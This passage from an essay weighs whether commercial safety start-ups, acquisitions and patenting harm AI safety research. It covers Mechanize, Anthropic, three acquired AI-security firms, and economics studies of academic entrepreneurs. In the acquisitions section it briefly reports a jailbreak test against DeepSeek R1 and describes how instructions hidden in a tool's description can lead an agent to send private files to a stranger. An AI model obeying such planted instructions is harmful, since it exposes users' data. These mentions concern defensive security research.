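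Part of that research also outlived the company, because Sharkey continued it at Apollo and then at Goodfire. A count by organisation would show two interpretability programmes that ended, one at a company and one at a nonprofit, even though Sharkey worked on much the same question at all three employers. Tracking researchers is probably a more useful way to judge whether companies damage research, since a line of work can survive the end of the organisation that paid for it as long as its researchers find somewhere else to do it.

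### Mechanize and its founders' former employer

The dispute over Mechanize concerns three people who left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, to start a company with a very different purpose. Epoch's donors include people worried about the risks of AI. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu, who had also co-founded Epoch, and Ege Erdil started Mechanize in 2025. The company builds simulated tasks for training and testing AI agents. Its declared aim is to help automate all work, which the founders think should happen sooner rather than later.

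One campaigner publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". His harshest critics mainly accused him of accepting money meant for AI safety, then using what he learned to speed up the technology his funders feared.

Barnett denied taking money earmarked for slowing AI and spending it on speeding AI up. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with no financial or operational overlap with his earlier work, and that it did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of the benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. He also rejected the idea that researchers owe permanent loyalty to the opinions of people who once funded their employer.

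In the exchange that followed, several people pointed out that Epoch's donors had paid for a better understanding of AI progress, not to slow it down. The critic who had made the main charge accepted this and corrected his wording, but he still thought it likely that Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had helped him see that he could profit from a company like Mechanize. Another critic thought the word "meaningfully" made it too easy for Barnett to evade the charge. Barnett replied that it was unfair to keep questioning him after a clear denial when nobody had produced any evidence.

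One commenter suggested a middle position, that people who accept substantial support from one side of a dispute may have a duty not to go straight to work for the other, but that the duty should expire after a while. He didn't think Barnett had broken it. Another commenter found the case hard to judge without knowing what Epoch's funders had believed and what conditions they had set.

Mechanize is poor evidence that commercial pressure changes people's research. Barnett had been arguing in public against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so investors didn't need to change his mind. Epoch remained a nonprofit and continued its research. The case does show that a research group can't control how its staff use their skills after they leave. The founders probably took with them mostly general knowledge of how AI is progressing, which no contract could have made them leave behind.

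The case may still affect research at other nonprofits. One critic worried that funders would become less willing to support forecasting groups whose staff disagree about AI risk, in case some staff later founded companies to speed up AI. That would harm the research, because a group whose members all share the donors' fears is less likely to notice when those fears are exaggerated.

### Why Anthropic is weak evidence

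Both sides cite Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Critics call it the clearest example of drift because it now trains some of the most capable models and competes to stay ahead. Defenders reply that it has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that it publishes a lot of safety research. Either way, Anthropic is a poor comparison for companies such as Apollo, Gray Swan or Theorem. A frontier developer sells its models and wins customers mainly by making them more capable, and it needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power to keep up with rivals. A company that sells monitors or proofs can grow without training a frontier model. It is more likely to drift by working on problems that matter less for safety, or by overstating what its product does.

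### When a larger company buys the start-up

An acquisition can end a research programme even if everyone at the start-up is still interested in it. The buyer takes over the budget and staff and usually replaces the board, so mission seats such as Apollo's would do little to protect the research unless their holders could block the sale. Three acquired companies that test or protect AI systems had different origins, and the acquisitions have so far affected their open work differently.

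| Company | Origin | Buyer | Open work since the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Research at Harvard University | Cisco, 2024 | Published tests of other companies' models; a freely available security model |
| Invariant Labs | Research at ETH Zurich | Snyk, 2025 | Snyk still offers the company's scanner as open source |
| Promptfoo | An engineer's open-source project | OpenAI, 2026 | The buyer promised to keep the tool open source |

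Robust Intelligence began in 2019, when Yaron Singer, a Harvard professor of computer science, and his former student Kojin Oshiba turned research on the weaknesses of machine-learning systems into a product. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, announced its purchase of the company in August 2024, and the team continued to publish. In January 2025, the team worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania on a test close to the company's original subject, and reported that all 50 harmful requests it tried got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model.

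A few months later a new group at Cisco, led by Singer, released a language model for security analysts and let anyone download it. This was also open research, but it used AI to defend ordinary computer networks, whereas Robust Intelligence had set out to find faults in AI. The change of subject fits what Cisco sells, and a count of publications would not show it.

Researchers from ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, founded Invariant Labs in 2024, and the software security firm Snyk bought it in June 2025. Invariant was best known for showing how an attacker could hide instructions in the description of a tool that an AI agent uses. The agent reads the description to learn what the tool does, and may then follow the hidden instructions, for example by sending private files to a stranger. Invariant released a free scanner that looks for such descriptions, and Snyk has kept it available.

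Some of the founders had also helped to create AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for testing whether agents resist such attacks. It belongs to a research group at ETH Zurich, so other researchers could go on using it even if Snyk lost interest in the subject. Professors who start a company can protect part of their research by leaving the shared tools with the university, but founders who come out of a fellowship usually have no laboratory to leave them with.

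Promptfoo grew out of an open-source project, not a research programme. Ian Webster started the project while he was an engineer at the messaging company Discord, and later built a company around it with Michael D'Angelo. Developers use it to test applications built on language models from any provider. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company.

Promptfoo's buyer, OpenAI, makes products that Promptfoo's users test, so the sale is worth comparing with the other two. Keeping the code open addresses the worry that OpenAI will tamper with the tests much better than the worry that it will neglect to build new ones. For example, a bank using the tool to choose between a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic can read the code to check that the tests treat both alike, but it can't see which new tests OpenAI has decided not to build.

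The three sales are too recent to show what will happen when the founders leave, as founders of purchased companies often do after a few years. Buyers also have reason to keep publishing at first, since it reassures customers and helps persuade researchers to stay.

### University scientists who patent or start firms

Economists have studied a similar question for much longer. Since the 1980s, many university scientists have patented their discoveries or founded firms, and their publications show what happened to their research afterwards. These studies have far larger samples than anyone could assemble from safety spinouts.

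Azoulay, Ding and Stuart followed 3,862 academic life scientists in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction of (Public) Research Output* (2009). They found that patenting increased the number of papers a scientist published and may have slightly improved their quality. They also found signs that scientists who patented were moving towards questions of commercial interest. This last result matters most for the dispute about safety companies, because a researcher can publish more papers after ceasing to work on the problem that donors cared about.

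Founding a firm takes more time than filing a patent, and the findings on founders are less consistent. *Faculty Entrepreneurs and Research Productivity* (Lowe and Gonzalez-Brambila, 2007) compared 150 academic founders at 15 institutions with their colleagues. The founders were already more productive, and their productivity did not fall after they started their firms. *Is Commercialization Good or Bad for Science?* (Buenstorf, 2009) studied directors of Germany's Max Planck institutes, who are among the country's most senior scientists. Inventing didn't seem to harm their research, but the longer-term results for those who founded companies were less reassuring.

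*Commercializing Science* (Toole and Czarnitzki, 2010) reports the most worrying result, that life scientists' academic output suffered when they started or joined firms. Toole and Czarnitzki identified these scientists from the records of an American grant scheme for small businesses and compared them with randomly chosen peers. They then combined this result with the number of university spin-offs between 1994 and 2004, and concluded that the loss to public research was large enough to matter.

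By contrast, *Attention to Exploration* (2022), a newer study by Fini, Perkmann and Ross, used data on all the scientists at one large research university and found that those who became entrepreneurs went on to explore topics that were new to them. Their later papers had more influence as a result. The researchers suggest that building a technology draws a scientist's attention to knowledge outside their own discipline. The change of topic that looks like drift to a donor may therefore be what makes the later work original.

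Patents can also affect other people's research. *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (Murray and Stern, 2007) examined 169 discoveries that scientists had both published and patented. A patent is usually granted some years after the paper appears, so the study could compare citations before and after the grant. Citations fell by roughly 10 to 20 per cent afterwards, relative to similar papers without a patent. The effect was modest, and it occurred even though anyone could still read the paper. When a company keeps its findings private, other researchers can't build on them at all.

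### Selection, and how far the results carry over

All these studies have to account for selection, because scientists who patent or found firms differ from those who don't. Suppose the founders at a university each published six papers a year before they started their firms and five afterwards, while their colleagues each published three throughout. Comparing the founders with their colleagues makes founding look harmless or even helpful, but comparing them with their own past shows a loss of one paper a year.

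Comparing scientists' output before and after they patent can also mislead, because they tend to patent during unusually productive periods. Their output might have kept rising for a while without the patent, or fallen back to normal whether or not they patented.

Azoulay and his colleagues dealt with this by weighting each scientist by one divided by the probability of the choice they made, so that less likely choices counted for more. Suppose there are 100 prolific scientists, half of whom patent, and 100 ordinary ones, a tenth of whom do. The 50 prolific patenters count double and the 10 ordinary ones count ten times, so each kind contributes 100 to the patenting group. The same calculation gives the non-patenting group 100 of each kind, so the two groups have the same mix of prolific and ordinary scientists. But researchers can only weight people by what they have recorded. If patenters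 were also more ambitious and nobody measured ambition, the bias would remain.

The results apply best to professors like Gray Swan's Zico Kolter, who usually keep a salary, students and a reason to publish when they start a firm. Most founders from fellowships have none of these and depend on the company for income. Toole and Czarnitzki's finding probably fits these founders best, though a study of university output would count a researcher's move to a company as a loss even if the company continued and published the research.

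The life sciences also differ from AI in how firms protect their ideas. A biotechnology company can patent a molecule and then publish, because the patent keeps rivals from selling it. Companies that sell AI tests or monitors rely more on being early and keeping their data private, so publishing is more likely to help their rivals.

Paper and citation counts cannot show whether research made AI safer. A much-cited paper may have no influence outside universities, and METR's reports and Apollo's system-card assessments may influence a developer's decision to release a model even if they never appear in a journal.

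A study of the fellowships themselves would avoid several of these problems. MATS already has mentors' ratings and the results of its extension reviews, so a researcher could compare fellows who founded companies with equally promising fellows from the same cohort who joined nonprofits. But the sample would be small, since the earlier estimate gave only about 25 founders among about 250 older alumni. If fellows published an average of two papers a year, with a standard deviation of two, the founders' average would have to differ from everyone else's by about 0.8 papers, or 40 per cent, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Several of those founders also started nonprofits, so even fewer could be used to measure how starting a company affects research.
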